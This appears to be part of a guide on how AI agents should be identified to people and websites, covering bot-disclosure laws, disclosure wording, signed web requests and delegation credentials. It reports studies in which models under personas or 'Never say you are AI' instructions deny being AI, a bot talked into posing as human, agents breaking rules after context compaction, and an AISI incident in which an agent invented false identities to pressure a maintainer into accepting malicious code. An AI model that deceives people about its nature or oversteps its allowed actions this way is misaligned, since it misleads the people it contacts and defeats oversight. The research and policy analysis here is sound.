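| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot online with a person in California | Intent to deceive, in order to make a sale or influence a vote | None stated in the section itself | In force since July 2019 |
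| Assembly Bill 410 | Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously | First message from a bot that could pass for a human | Court orders, and $1,000 per violation | Held in committee in August 2025 |
| AI AGENT Act | Agents' providers and major online platforms | An agent's access to a platform on a user's behalf | Federal penalties and loss of registration | Pending in a Senate committee |

The 2019 law prohibits a specific kind of deception and does not create a general duty to disclose. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (2019), a person breaks the law only by using a bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity. The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.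 For this law, a bot is an online account that runs automatically, with a person behind almost none of what it does or posts. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example.

The email about river data would not break this law, even if it were unlabelled and the maintainer took the agent for a student, because the agent is not buying or selling anything and the email has nothing to do with an election. If the agent later negotiated to buy a licence to the data, a prosecutor would still have to prove that whoever used the agent meant to deceive the maintainer.

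Assembly Bill 410 would have covered the email. The person using the bot would have had to ensure that its first message disclosed that it was a bot, that it answered truthfully when asked, and that it did not mislead anyone about its identity. The bot would not have had to name its principal. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it on 29 August 2025.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the bill, arguing that a disclosure requirement for all bots, not just deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and would violate the right to free speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls both points debatable in *AB 410*, its analysis of the bill. It cites a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection weakens as an AI system acts more autonomously, because its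 output is less closely connected to a human's own expression. The committee also notes that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, but accepts that some bots may follow a person's message so closely that a duty to disclose would affect that person's speech. The research agent was not following a person's message that closely, since it chose on its own to write to the maintainer.

The committee also considered whether developers could comply. An opening notice is easy to program, but making sure that a bot never claims to be human is harder. The committee described a mock call from a dermatology office that the magazine WIRED used to test a customer service bot from the company Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the tester easily persuaded it to pose as a human.

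### Rules for automated calls

Telephone rules can require more information than bot laws do. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a business in California that automatically dials people and plays a recorded message must begin the call with a live human voice. The speaker must state the nature of the call and the business's name, address and telephone number, ask whether the person agrees to hear the recording, and say so if the recording uses an artificial voice. The person called therefore learns who is responsible for the call and whether the recorded voice is artificial.

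This rule fits a conversational agent badly. It depends on there being a recorded message to consent to, but an agent like Google's Duplex composes its side of the conversation during the call. Requiring a human to open each call would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

At the federal level, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, acted against robocalls with AI-generated voices in February 2024. According to the committee, the measure outlaws such calls when they are meant to scam people and allows state attorneys general to pursue the callers, but does not in itself protect or educate the people who receive the calls. A ban on fraudulent calls also does not specify what an honest business's agent should say when it phones a restaurant.

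### The AI AGENT Act

Warner introduced his bill on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would let users authorise agents to act for them on major online platforms, for instance to shop or change account settings. The platforms would have to admit these agents on the same terms as the users. The agents' providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and certify that they meet duties on privacy, security and loyalty to the user.

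Agents would have to identify themselves as one condition of access to a platform. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that agents would enter through a separate interface instead of operating the user's browser as if they were the user. NIST would choose or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions, and for proving what the user has consented to. The FTC could remove providers that break the rules from its register and seek penalties, possibly for each user affected.

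The bill would partly answer the objection that disclosure makes it easier for platforms to block agents. A platform could not simply exclude third-party agents or favour its own, and would have to report refusals to the FTC. For a man who cannot see well enough to use a booking website, these rules could make it safe for his agent to identify itself, at least on the platforms the bill covers. The bill would not settle when an agent's actions legally bind him, or who bears the loss if the agent books the wrong hotel.

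The bill is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to change. It would probably do little for the maintainer, because her dataset's website is not a major platform and none of the bill's four main components, as listed by the firm, requires telling the reader of an email that an agent wrote it.

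## Telling a person: statements in messages and calls

EU law leaves the wording of a disclosure to the company that provides the agent. For the email about river data, a bare version might read:

> An AI agent wrote and sent this email.

A fuller version might read:

> An AI agent run by Tallis Software wrote and sent this email for Martin Keller. No person checked it first. To speak to someone about it, call Tallis on 555 0142 and quote job 7731.

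The bare version corrects the maintainer's likely belief that a person wrote to her, but it doesn't tell her whom to complain to. The fuller version adds the principal, the operator and a way to reach a human. The job number lets Tallis find the running copy that wrote to the maintainer. The statement leaves out that Keller is thinking of buying a house by the river, which the maintainer doesn't need to know.

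She cannot verify either version from the email alone, since a scammer could write the same words. The fuller version at least gives her something to check, as long as she looks up the company's phone number herself instead of trusting the one in the email.

On the phone, the agent would have to spread the same information across the call. It could open with "Hello, this is an AI agent calling for Martin Keller" and give the phone number and job number at the end, or when the maintainer asks, because few people can write them down in the first seconds of a call.

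### From the operator's rule to the message

Suppose Tallis requires its agent to always disclose that it is an AI. Its engineers can put this rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. The model then determines the wording and placement of the statement. Alternatively, ordinary software can add a fixed sentence after the model finishes the email, when the model can no longer change it. On a call, the software could play a recorded sentence before the model starts speaking.

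According to *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a company that builds a product on a model can leave out labels of the second kind, and even a well-meaning company may label its website chat but forget its phone line. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, want developers to train models to say that they are AI whenever someone asks. Models would then do this in any product a company built on them.

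Their argument is strongest when the operator is dishonest, because a scammer will not label his own calls. For an honest operator such as Tallis, a label added by software is more dependable, at least for the first message. The two methods deal with different problems:

| Problem | Instruction to the model | Label added by software |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits the statement or words it vaguely | Does not prevent this | Prevents this |
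| The maintainer writes back to ask whether she is dealing with a person | The model can answer truthfully | The label cannot answer, and the model's reply may contradict it |
| The agent uses a website's contact form instead of email | The model may still include the statement | No label, unless the software covers forms too |
| Keller rewrites the draft and sends it himself | He can delete the statement | The label may be missing, or wrongly describe his own email as the agent's |

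Tallis could sensibly use both, and add a filter that checks the model's replies before they are sent. Gausen and colleagues explain that such a filter can detect a question about identity and either insert a disclosure or block an evasive answer. Operators can update a filter without retraining the model, but people can word messages to get past it.

Placement also affects when people see a disclosure and whether they notice it. Gausen and colleagues reproduce the notices on two chat websites, Claude and Character.AI, both in small type, and suggest that the design may be deliberate. They also note that people stop noticing warnings they see often. In an email, the maintainer sees a label below the signature only after she has read the question and perhaps started on the answer. If the label is the first line, she may see it in her inbox before she opens the message.

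The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products, found that most did not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they were AI. The survey predates the EU's duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI, so practice may have changed since.

### Whether models admit to being AI

A label at the top of the email does little good if the maintainer asks "Are you a person?" and the model answers yes. Several teams have tested how models respond to this question, and the answers depend heavily on the system prompt.

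Gausen and colleagues asked six text models whether they were AI. They put 20 versions of the question to each model ten times under each of 35 system prompts, for 7,000 replies per model. Under neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the prompt gave the model a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman named Jane, the disclosure rate fell below 50 percent for most of them.

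A professional role has a similar effect. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models about their expertise, including how they had acquired it, and collected 19,200 replies. Under neutral prompts, at least 99.8 percent of replies acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. Under four professional personas, the average was 36.2 percent, ranging from 60.1 percent for a financial adviser to 24 percent for a neurosurgeon. Diep never asked directly whether the model was an AI, so many of the other replies may only have omitted the fact, but some described attending medical school and performing surgery for years.

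Honest companies also give agents personas, so these results matter for them. Tallis might name its agent "Anna from the research team" to make its emails friendlier, without meaning to deceive anyone.

*RealityTest* (2026), a larger study from AISI, used questions that people had written or spoken. The researchers gave 17 text models and 6 speech models various roles, with no instruction about identity, and asked them directly whether they were AI. In text, disclosure ranged from 8 percent for Mistral Large to 92 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. In speech, it ranged from 10 to 57 percent. Models from the same developer could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13 percent of the time and its GPT-5.1 86 percent.

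The estimated rate also varied with the situation. It was 29 percent in text and 22 percent in speech when the model played someone contacting a stranger unprompted, and 72 percent in text when its role was to collect information. The email about river data has elements of both situations, so neither figure applies directly to it.

Models explicitly instructed to conceal that they are AI rarely disclose it. Under such an instruction, every text model that Gausen and colleagues tested disclosed less than 1.5 percent of the time. In *RealityTest*, the best performers, three in text and three in speech, disclosed only 3 to 27 percent of the time after researchers added "Never say you are AI" to their prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90 percent with no role or instruction to below 5 percent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5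 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to keep up a human persona. Researchers asked each model five questions, 20 times each, and none of the 300 replies disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

An operator can recover some of the lost disclosure by adding an instruction, but how much depends heavily on the wording. In a separate experiment with 12,800 replies, Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, and disclosure rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent. The general instruction "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2 percent. Gausen and colleagues tried a stricter sentence, "Always disclose you are AI when asked", in prompts that also told the model to hide its identity, and disclosure stayed below 25 percent. Tallis should therefore write a specific rule and check that nothing else in the prompt conflicts with it. Even a line such as "always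 stay in character" may weaken it.

All this assumes that people ask whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* showed 784 people in 49 countries conversations in which the other party might be an AI, and asked what they would say next to find out. People asked directly in only 31 percent of the responses. In others they asked about the speaker's life or requested a video call, and in 37 percent they did not probe the speaker's identity at all. The phrasing of the question also explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did. Both findings strengthen the case for disclosure at first contact.

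These experiments tested how models answer questions, not whether an agent with a disclosure rule puts the statement at the top of its first email, so their figures don't measure how often such a rule fails. The models tested were available by spring 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

If the maintainer doubts the answer, she can't rely on detection instead. Listeners in one experiment that *RealityTest* cites recognised AI-generated speech only 60 percent of the time. Software could try to recognise an automated caller by its timing, but *FEND* (2026), a paper on detection in automated phone calls, points out that an operator can easily change its system's pacing to avoid this. Mistakes also harm people, because a system that takes a person for a machine may talk over her or hang up. The researchers regard detection as an addition to disclosure and worry that relying on it could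 make it seem normal for callers not to disclose that they are automated.

### How the statement gets lost

An agent may follow an instruction in its first email but no longer have it by its fortieth. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the surrounding software replaces earlier steps with a summary, a process known as compaction. If that summary describes the task but omits the instruction, the model no longer has it.

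In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break their rules after their history is compacted into a summary. He gave seven models rules such as "send no email outside the company", followed by a long series of routine tasks and finally a request that would break the rule. The experiment had 1,323 runs in total. The models never broke a rule when they could see the full history. After compaction they broke one in 30 percent of runs, though individual models ranged from 0 to 59 percent. Five of the models together broke the rule in 38 percent of the cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

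The rule's source made the greatest practical difference. In a smaller test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left intact. When a user had given the rule in conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Tallis's disclosure rule would probably be safe in the system prompt, but if Keller types "always mention my name" at the start of the job, that instruction could disappear. Software can prevent this by adding the rules back after every summary, which reduced violations to zero in Chen's main experiment.

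Chen did not test a disclosure rule. The closest of his nine rules, which required agents to write emails only in English, showed the largest increase, 67 points. He also tightly limited the length of summaries, and longer summaries omitted fewer rules, so an operator who allows longer summaries should expect smaller effects.

The disclosure instruction can get lost faster when an agent delegates work. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system in which a main agent hands parts of a job to subagents. A subagent's only information about the earlier work is a brief that the main agent writes, and the main agent cannot watch the subagent's steps. If Tallis used this design and the brief read "find out why the records have a gap, and write to whoever maintains them", the subagent could email the maintainer without having received the disclosure rule. Tallis could repeat the rule in every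 subagent's system prompt. It could also have the agents' shared email tool add the label, so that the label would not depend on what any agent had read.

Tallis can't control what happens to the email after it arrives. If the maintainer forwards all of it to a colleague, he will see the label, but the label is lost if she pastes only the question into a chat or her email program shortens the message to "Keller asks about missing river data". Putting "AI agent" in the sender's name or the subject line makes the disclosure more likely to reach other readers, though neither helps if she copies a single paragraph. Labelling every email in a thread, not just the first, also informs a colleague who writes to the agent himself.

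People who read a copy of an agent's message but never contact the agent are harder to reach, as are the unknown audiences of an agent's social media posts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes identifying and notifying everyone affected as a serious engineering and governance problem for companies whose agents can use many tools.

### Agents that invented people

In July 2026, an AI agent in a government test created several false identities online while trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the agent used these identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

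AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or specifically forbidden it. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

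The figure of 10 runs in 122 covers every kind of unsanctioned action, and most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so the figure is not the rate at which agents pretend to be human. AISI does not report having given the agents a disclosure rule, so the case is also not evidence that agents ignore such rules.

Software can label only the messages that pass through it, so the label in Tallis's email tool covers only email sent with that tool. An agent with unrestricted internet access can open an account on another platform and write to people there under any name. To label everything its agent sends, an operator must also restrict the routes by which the agent can reach people. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access to its cybersecurity tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

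## Telling a website: names, signatures and proof of who is behind the agent

With each query from Tallis's agent, the server receives only a name the sender chose, an internet address and, if the operator supports it, a cryptographic signature. It does not receive the label on Tallis's email.

### Names and addresses

Browsers and most other programs send a user-agent string with every web request, a short line that names the software. Tallis's agent might send:

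> User-Agent: TallisResearch/2.1

The maintainer can search her server's logs for this name, count the agent's queries and limit them. However, the name is self-declared, so anyone can put "TallisResearch/2.1" in their own program, and Tallis can make its agent send an ordinary browser's name instead.

Tallis might have an innocent reason to do so. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that an agent that operates a real browser may need to present itself as that browser so that pages display properly. Six of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made their traffic look like a person's.

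An internet address is harder to fake than a name, because the server sends its reply to that address and an impostor elsewhere would not receive it. Operators can publish the address ranges their agents use. If a request uses Tallis's name but comes from outside Tallis's ranges, the server can treat it as an imitation.

Published address ranges also have problems. A small operator usually rents its servers from a cloud company, which already lists the addresses as its own. Tallis can list them as its agents' addresses, but a website has little evidence beyond Tallis's own claim that they belong to its agents. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. If Keller runs an agent on his own laptop, its requests come from his home connection, which no operator's list will include.

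Senders who want to avoid recognition can change both the name and the address. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, Jon Roberts of the publisher People Inc. says that as his company blocks each approach, bots that first came under their own names come anonymously, then pose as people or as Google's crawler, and finally connect through people's home internet connections. The Financial Times saw a single account try to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 addresses. A limit on requests per address would hardly have slowed it, since the average was fewer than two.

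A shared password would identify Tallis's agent more reliably. But Tallis would need a separate arrangement with every website, and it doesn't know in advance which websites its agent will visit.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a website check who signed a request, even if the site has never dealt with the operator. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the specification, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and its details may still change. Some operators already send an older form of one of its headers.

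The protocol uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical link between them. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can check them but cannot create them. Tallis keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. A signed request then works as follows:

1. Tallis puts its public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. When the agent makes a request, Tallis's software adds three headers. They contain the location of the directory, a list of what the signature covers and for how long, and the signature itself.
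3. The website's server fetches the directory and finds the right key. It keeps a copy, so it does not have to fetch the directory for every request.
4. The server uses the key to check the signature against the request it received. The check fails if anyone has changed a part that the signature covers, or if the signature has expired.

Ordinary software can do all of this without involving the language model.

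Suppose the agent asks for the readings that station 14 took in March. This version of its request shortens the key identifier and the signature, and leaves out the "https" prefix of Tallis's address:

```
GET /levels?station=14&month=2026-03 HTTP/1.1
Host: riverdata.example
User-Agent: TallisResearch/2.1
Signature-Agent: sig="agents.tallis.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent";key="sig");
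                 created=1791795600;
                 expires=1791795900;
                 keyid="k7Qx...9dLw";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:pT4m...Zw==:
```

| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `User-Agent` | The self-declared name, which this signature does not cover |
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where Tallis publishes its keys |
| `"@method"` | The signature covers the type of request, here GET, which asks for a page |
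| `"@target-uri"` | It covers the full address of the page, including the station and month |
| `"signature-agent"` | It covers the location of Tallis's keys, so nobody can substitute another |
| `created` and `expires` | Tallis signed at 09:00 UTC on 12 October 2026, and the signature expires at 09:05 |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, which the server uses to find it in the directory |
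| `tag` | The signature follows the Web Bot Auth rules |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

A company that handles traffic for the maintainer's website, such as Cloudflare, can run these checks for her and pass on the result.

A server may also be unable to complete a check, for instance because Tallis's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise servers to record such a request as "unverified" instead of "invalid", since the failure is not evidence that the sender did anything wrong. A server that receives no signature may reject the request and ask for one.

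### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at Tallis's address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The server has checked a web domain, and the maintainer has to learn elsewhere that the domain belongs to the company Tallis. A fraudster could register a similar domain, publish their own keys there and sign every request correctly.

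The signature does let her recognise the same sender again. Tallis is identified by the address of its key directory, so her website can still recognise it after it moves to new servers or replaces its keys. But an operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again with a new one. The draft's protocol is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

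Anyone who steals Tallis's private key can sign requests as Tallis. The company can remove the key from its directory, but a server may still accept it until its saved copy of the directory expires, which takes a day with the settings in the draft's example. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only remedy that works faster. Short lifetimes help against someone who has copied a few signatures, but a thief who has the key can keep signing new requests.

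Copying a signature and using it again is called replay. The draft lets an operator sign little more than the name of the website it is contacting, and recommends that signatures last no longer than 24 hours. Someone who copied such a signature, perhaps from a server's logs, could request anything from that website, including the whole dataset, until the signature expired. The signature in the example is much safer because it lasts five minutes and covers one exact address, so anyone who copied it could only request the March readings again.

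Replay is more dangerous when the agent fills in a form. The text it enters is sent in the body of the request, and the signature does not cover the body unless the operator also signs a digest, a short code calculated from the text. Without a digest, someone who copied the request the agent sent to the maintainer's contact form could replace the agent's question with an insult, and the signature would still be valid. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and calculating one would slow down agents that send large amounts of data.

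Intermediaries cause different problems. If a company between Tallis and the website changes the order of the terms in a page's address, the signature in the example fails even though the request is honest. If the agent uses a browser that runs on another company's servers, both companies can sign, and the browser company's signature can cover Tallis's. This shows that the browser company forwarded a request signed by Tallis, but not that Tallis authorised the browser company to act for it. If only the browser company signs, the website learns nothing about Tallis.

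Finally, Tallis may use the same key for all its clients. Keller's queries and everyone else's would then have the same identifier. If one client's job went wrong and sent twelve thousand queries, a maintainer relying on the signature alone could only block all of Tallis's clients or none of them. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for separate agents, but warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person. They leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol.

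### Which agents sign their requests

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products that signed its requests. Other companies had already announced plans to do so. Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, published in August 2025, includes statements of support from Block, which makes the open-source agent Goose, and Browserbase, which runs browsers for other companies' AI products. In its own announcement, Browserbase compares the signature to a passport, which it admits is useful only where others accept it and can check it.

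In late 2026, consumer agents still varied in whether they gave websites proof of their identity. In *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, Brent Maynard of the security company Akamai writes that Meta's Muse does not provide a verifiable identity. OpenAI's dots signs its requests when it runs in the cloud, but not when it works through the customer's own computer. Maynard also quotes OpenAI advising customers whose cloud browser gets blocked to ask the agent to use their connected computer instead. A website that blocks the signed version may therefore receive the same agent again without a signature. Akamai sells bot-management tools, so it benefits if website owners worry about unidentified agents, but OpenAI's advice is fairly clear evidence that signing is not yet consistent even within one product.

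Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had more than 800 entries by November 2026 and received about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update. Cloudflare prefers that they identify themselves with Web Bot Auth, but the number of entries does not show how many sign their requests.

Some publishers want the law to require identification. In September 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, brought together more than 300 publishing executives to lobby for the federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. Digiday reports that the bill would force hidden crawlers to identify themselves and state their purpose. British and American publishers asked the UK government for a similar law in October. Such a law would be hard to enforce if a user-agent string satisfied it, because websites could not tell a true name from a copied one.

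### Agent IDs and the Signature Agent Card

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, proposes agent IDs, which could let the maintainer trace the queries to the running copy on job 7731 without learning Keller's name. Tallis could send the ID as an extra header and include it in the signature so nobody else could change it in transit.

The Signature Agent Card describes the service instead of the running copy. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, define it as a file that an operator publishes for websites' software to read. In the June 2026 version, Tallis's card could include:

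- the agent's name and a web page about what it does with the data it collects
- an email address for complaints
- the user-agent string and internet addresses to expect
- the purpose of the data collection and the kind of content the agent looks for
- how many requests to expect, and how a website can slow them down
- which instructions it obeys in robots.txt, a file in which websites ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages

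The email address would help the maintainer most, because a signature gives her no one to write to. She could also compare the expected request rate with what her server can handle, and later with her logs. But Tallis writes its own card, and nearly every field is optional. Checking the signatures can show her that the card and keys come from Tallis, but not that Tallis keeps to the stated rate.

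The card has no field that names the principal. It also has no field for safety tests or earlier incidents, though the agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed could include both. That proposed card would be the same for Keller as for Tallis's other clients, so it could not include what he wants to know about the river.

In one field, an operator must choose between "fetcher", for requests that a user initiates, and "crawler", for autonomous scanning. These categories were made for older bots and are hard to apply here, because Keller started the job but the agent decided to query this website and chose what to ask for. "Fetcher" is probably the better answer, though it could lead the maintainer to expect one query when she may get thousands.

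On 27 October 2026 the card was in its fourth revision and was still a proposal by Guerreiro and colleagues that no IETF working group had adopted. Meunier and Major allow an agent to add a signed header stating its intent for a particular request. The maintainer would then know that the statement came from Tallis's address and that nobody had altered it, but she still couldn't check whether it was true.

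### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a record, which the recipient can verify, that a principal has authorised an agent to do certain things. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build one by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. They use three linked tokens, which are small digital records that software can check:

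1. A user token identifies Keller. It comes from a service that he already logs in to.
2. An agent token identifies the agent and describes it.
3. A delegation token records that Keller authorises this agent, what it may do and until when.

The delegation token refers to the other two, so a thief cannot attach Keller's permission to a different agent. With all three, the website learns who the principal is and what he has allowed. If Keller authorised the agent only to read public data and ask questions, the website could refuse when the agent tried to accept licence terms on his behalf.

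Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, wants such a record to include more. She wants it to identify the principal, whoever granted the authority, and the actor, and to state which acts are permitted, their limits, and whether the authority is still valid. It should also state whether several people must act together and whether the agent may pass its authority on. The person who grants authority is not always the principal. If Keller's insurer wanted the flood data, the insurer would be the principal, but an employee would authorise the agent, and the website would also need evidence that she could act for the company.

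Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems can supply this evidence. She found them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, only partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She described the last step, confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority, as still "to be built". Her ratings concern government services, but a private website that relies on government ID would face the same gaps.

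A website can check authority against its own record of what each user has allowed, or against an official register, as online services can do through Finland's Suomi.fi. It can also accept a credential that the agent carries, which Eichholtzer compares to a sealed letter of authority. The maintainer has no account for Keller, so she has no record of his permissions. A credential would suit her best, if her software can read it and she trusts its issuer.

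Engineers are also trying to prevent agents from using stolen permissions. An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the token to a signing key, so the sender must also prove it has the key. The draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF.

### Approving exact terms

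The identity company Proof launched a commercial version of this idea in October 2026. Its open protocol, x401, lets a website ask an agent to prove whom it acts for and what that person approved. According to the company's announcement in PYMNTS, *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, users keep a verified legal identity in a digital wallet and approve each transaction on their own device. The wallet signs the exact terms, so the signature no longer matches if the agent changes the amount or the recipient.

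This would suit Keller if his agent bought a licence to the data. He could approve a price of €200, and the maintainer could confirm his approval. It suits the earlier research less well, because he couldn't approve the exact queries before the agent worked out which ones it needed. He could either give a broad permission such as "read public data", which leaves most decisions to the agent, or approve every step himself.

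In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the identity programme in NIST's cybersecurity division, warns that frequent approval requests can lead to "consent exhaustion". If Keller has to approve forty requests in an afternoon, he will probably stop reading them. The website would then receive valid proof of consent that he gave without knowing what he had agreed to. Exact approval therefore makes most sense for payments and other steps that are hard to reverse, while broader permissions can cover the rest.

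### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, a framework in which how much user information a website requires depends on the risk. Tools for Humanity is the company behind World ID, a credential meant to show that its holder is a real person. The proposal builds on Web Bot Auth, which would still identify the agent and its operator.

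Biometric Update describes four levels of user identification. For the river data they would work roughly like this:

| Level | What the website learns about Keller | What the maintainer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing; it sees only Tallis's agent | Limit or block the agent for all Tallis's clients |
| Session | These queries belong to one session of one running copy | Stop that session without affecting other clients |
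| Account | The same user has come back, though not necessarily who he is | Trust him more over time, or block only him |
| Unique | An identifier from a third party that stays the same on every website | Apply a limit to one person even if he changes operator |

Session identification would be enough for the maintainer, who mainly wants to stop a runaway job without blocking everyone else. A bank that lets an agent move money would have reason to ask for more. At the highest level, the identifier could come from a government ID or World ID.

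An account identifier can come from Tallis itself, and Tallis could give a blocked client a new one. The proposal tries to discourage this by requiring operators to act against users whom websites report for abuse, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to ask for evidence of such controls before it grants an operator verified status. Websites would also track the reputation of returning users, making it easier to notice people who keep changing identifiers to escape their history.

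A Cloudflare product in early access already does some of this. It can detect whether a personal agent made a login or sign-up request. It also lets the website block one hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one user, without blocking the agent for everyone. This would not help with the river data if people can read it without an account.

Most of the framework is still a plan. Cloudflare has announced a coalition that will take well-defined problems to the IETF, but gave no timetable. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the coalition's members are unnamed. Both companies also stand to gain, since Cloudflare would decide which operators count as verified on its network and Tools for Humanity supplies one of the identifiers for the highest level. This is a good reason for the IETF to set the standards, because competitors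 can object to them there.

Cloudflare's main proposal also covers only agents that run off the user's device. If Keller ran his own agent at home, no company would be there to issue a session identifier or answer complaints about him.

### Selective disclosure

Keller may be willing to prove that he authorised the agent but not to give his name. Selective disclosure lets him show part of a credential while the website can still check that the part is genuine. One common method works like this:

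1. The issuer takes each fact in the credential, such as Keller's name or the agent's permission to read public data, and adds a different random number to it.
2. It turns each combination into a hash, a short code that cannot practically be turned back into the original, and signs the list of hashes.
3. When a website asks about the agent's permission, Keller's wallet sends the signed list, the permission and its random number.
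4. The server calculates the hash again and finds it on the list. It now knows that the issuer vouched for the permission.

The hash of Keller's name is also on the list, but it does not reveal the name. The random number stops the website from testing likely names until one matches. The maintainer would learn that an identified person had allowed the agent to read public data until, for example, 31 October. If something went wrong, the issuer or Tallis could still identify Keller.

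Hiding the name does not always prevent tracking. If Keller's wallet sends the same signed list to two websites, the sites can compare lists and see that they dealt with the same person. The wallet can avoid this by using a fresh copy of the credential for each website. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows Keller holds a valid credential without revealing it. Neither method helps at the highest level of Trusted Agent Delegation, where the identifier is meant to be the same everywhere.

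The company that checks credentials can also learn what agents do. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports on a webinar by Indicio, which promotes digital credentials as the way to identify agents' users. The speakers warn that a company running a central list of approved agents would see every booking the agents make. A credential that the website can check itself avoids this, though the website may still need to find out whether the issuer has cancelled it.

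A website does not need a personal identifier just to limit traffic. Cloudflare is helping to develop MOLE, a protocol meant to limit requests without identifying individual users. Web Bot Auth does not keep operators anonymous, and Meunier and Major advise operators who do not want their agents to identify themselves to use something else.

Selective disclosure also protects Keller only if websites ask for no more than they need. If an airline refuses every agent whose user withholds his name, Keller can't book the flight without giving his.

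### Sub-agents

Suppose Tallis's main agent writes the email and starts a subagent to run the queries. If both use Tallis's signing key, the website's maintainer can see that the same operator is responsible, but not that a second agent is involved. If each running copy had its own identifier, the maintainer could tell the two agents apart but might think the subagent was working on a different client's job. Chan and colleagues proposed linking agents' IDs to trace scam calls. Such a link would let the maintainer report both agents under job 7731.

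Authority is harder to establish, because Keller authorised the main agent and may not have known that it would hand over part of the work. Eichholtzer's record would state whether Keller allowed that. If he did, the main agent could issue the subagent a credential with the same permissions or fewer. Keller allowed reading and asking questions, but the subagent needs only to read, so its credential could permit only that. The website could follow the chain back from the subagent to Keller and check that no step added a permission. If the subagent then tried to submit a question through the contact form, the website could refuse it.

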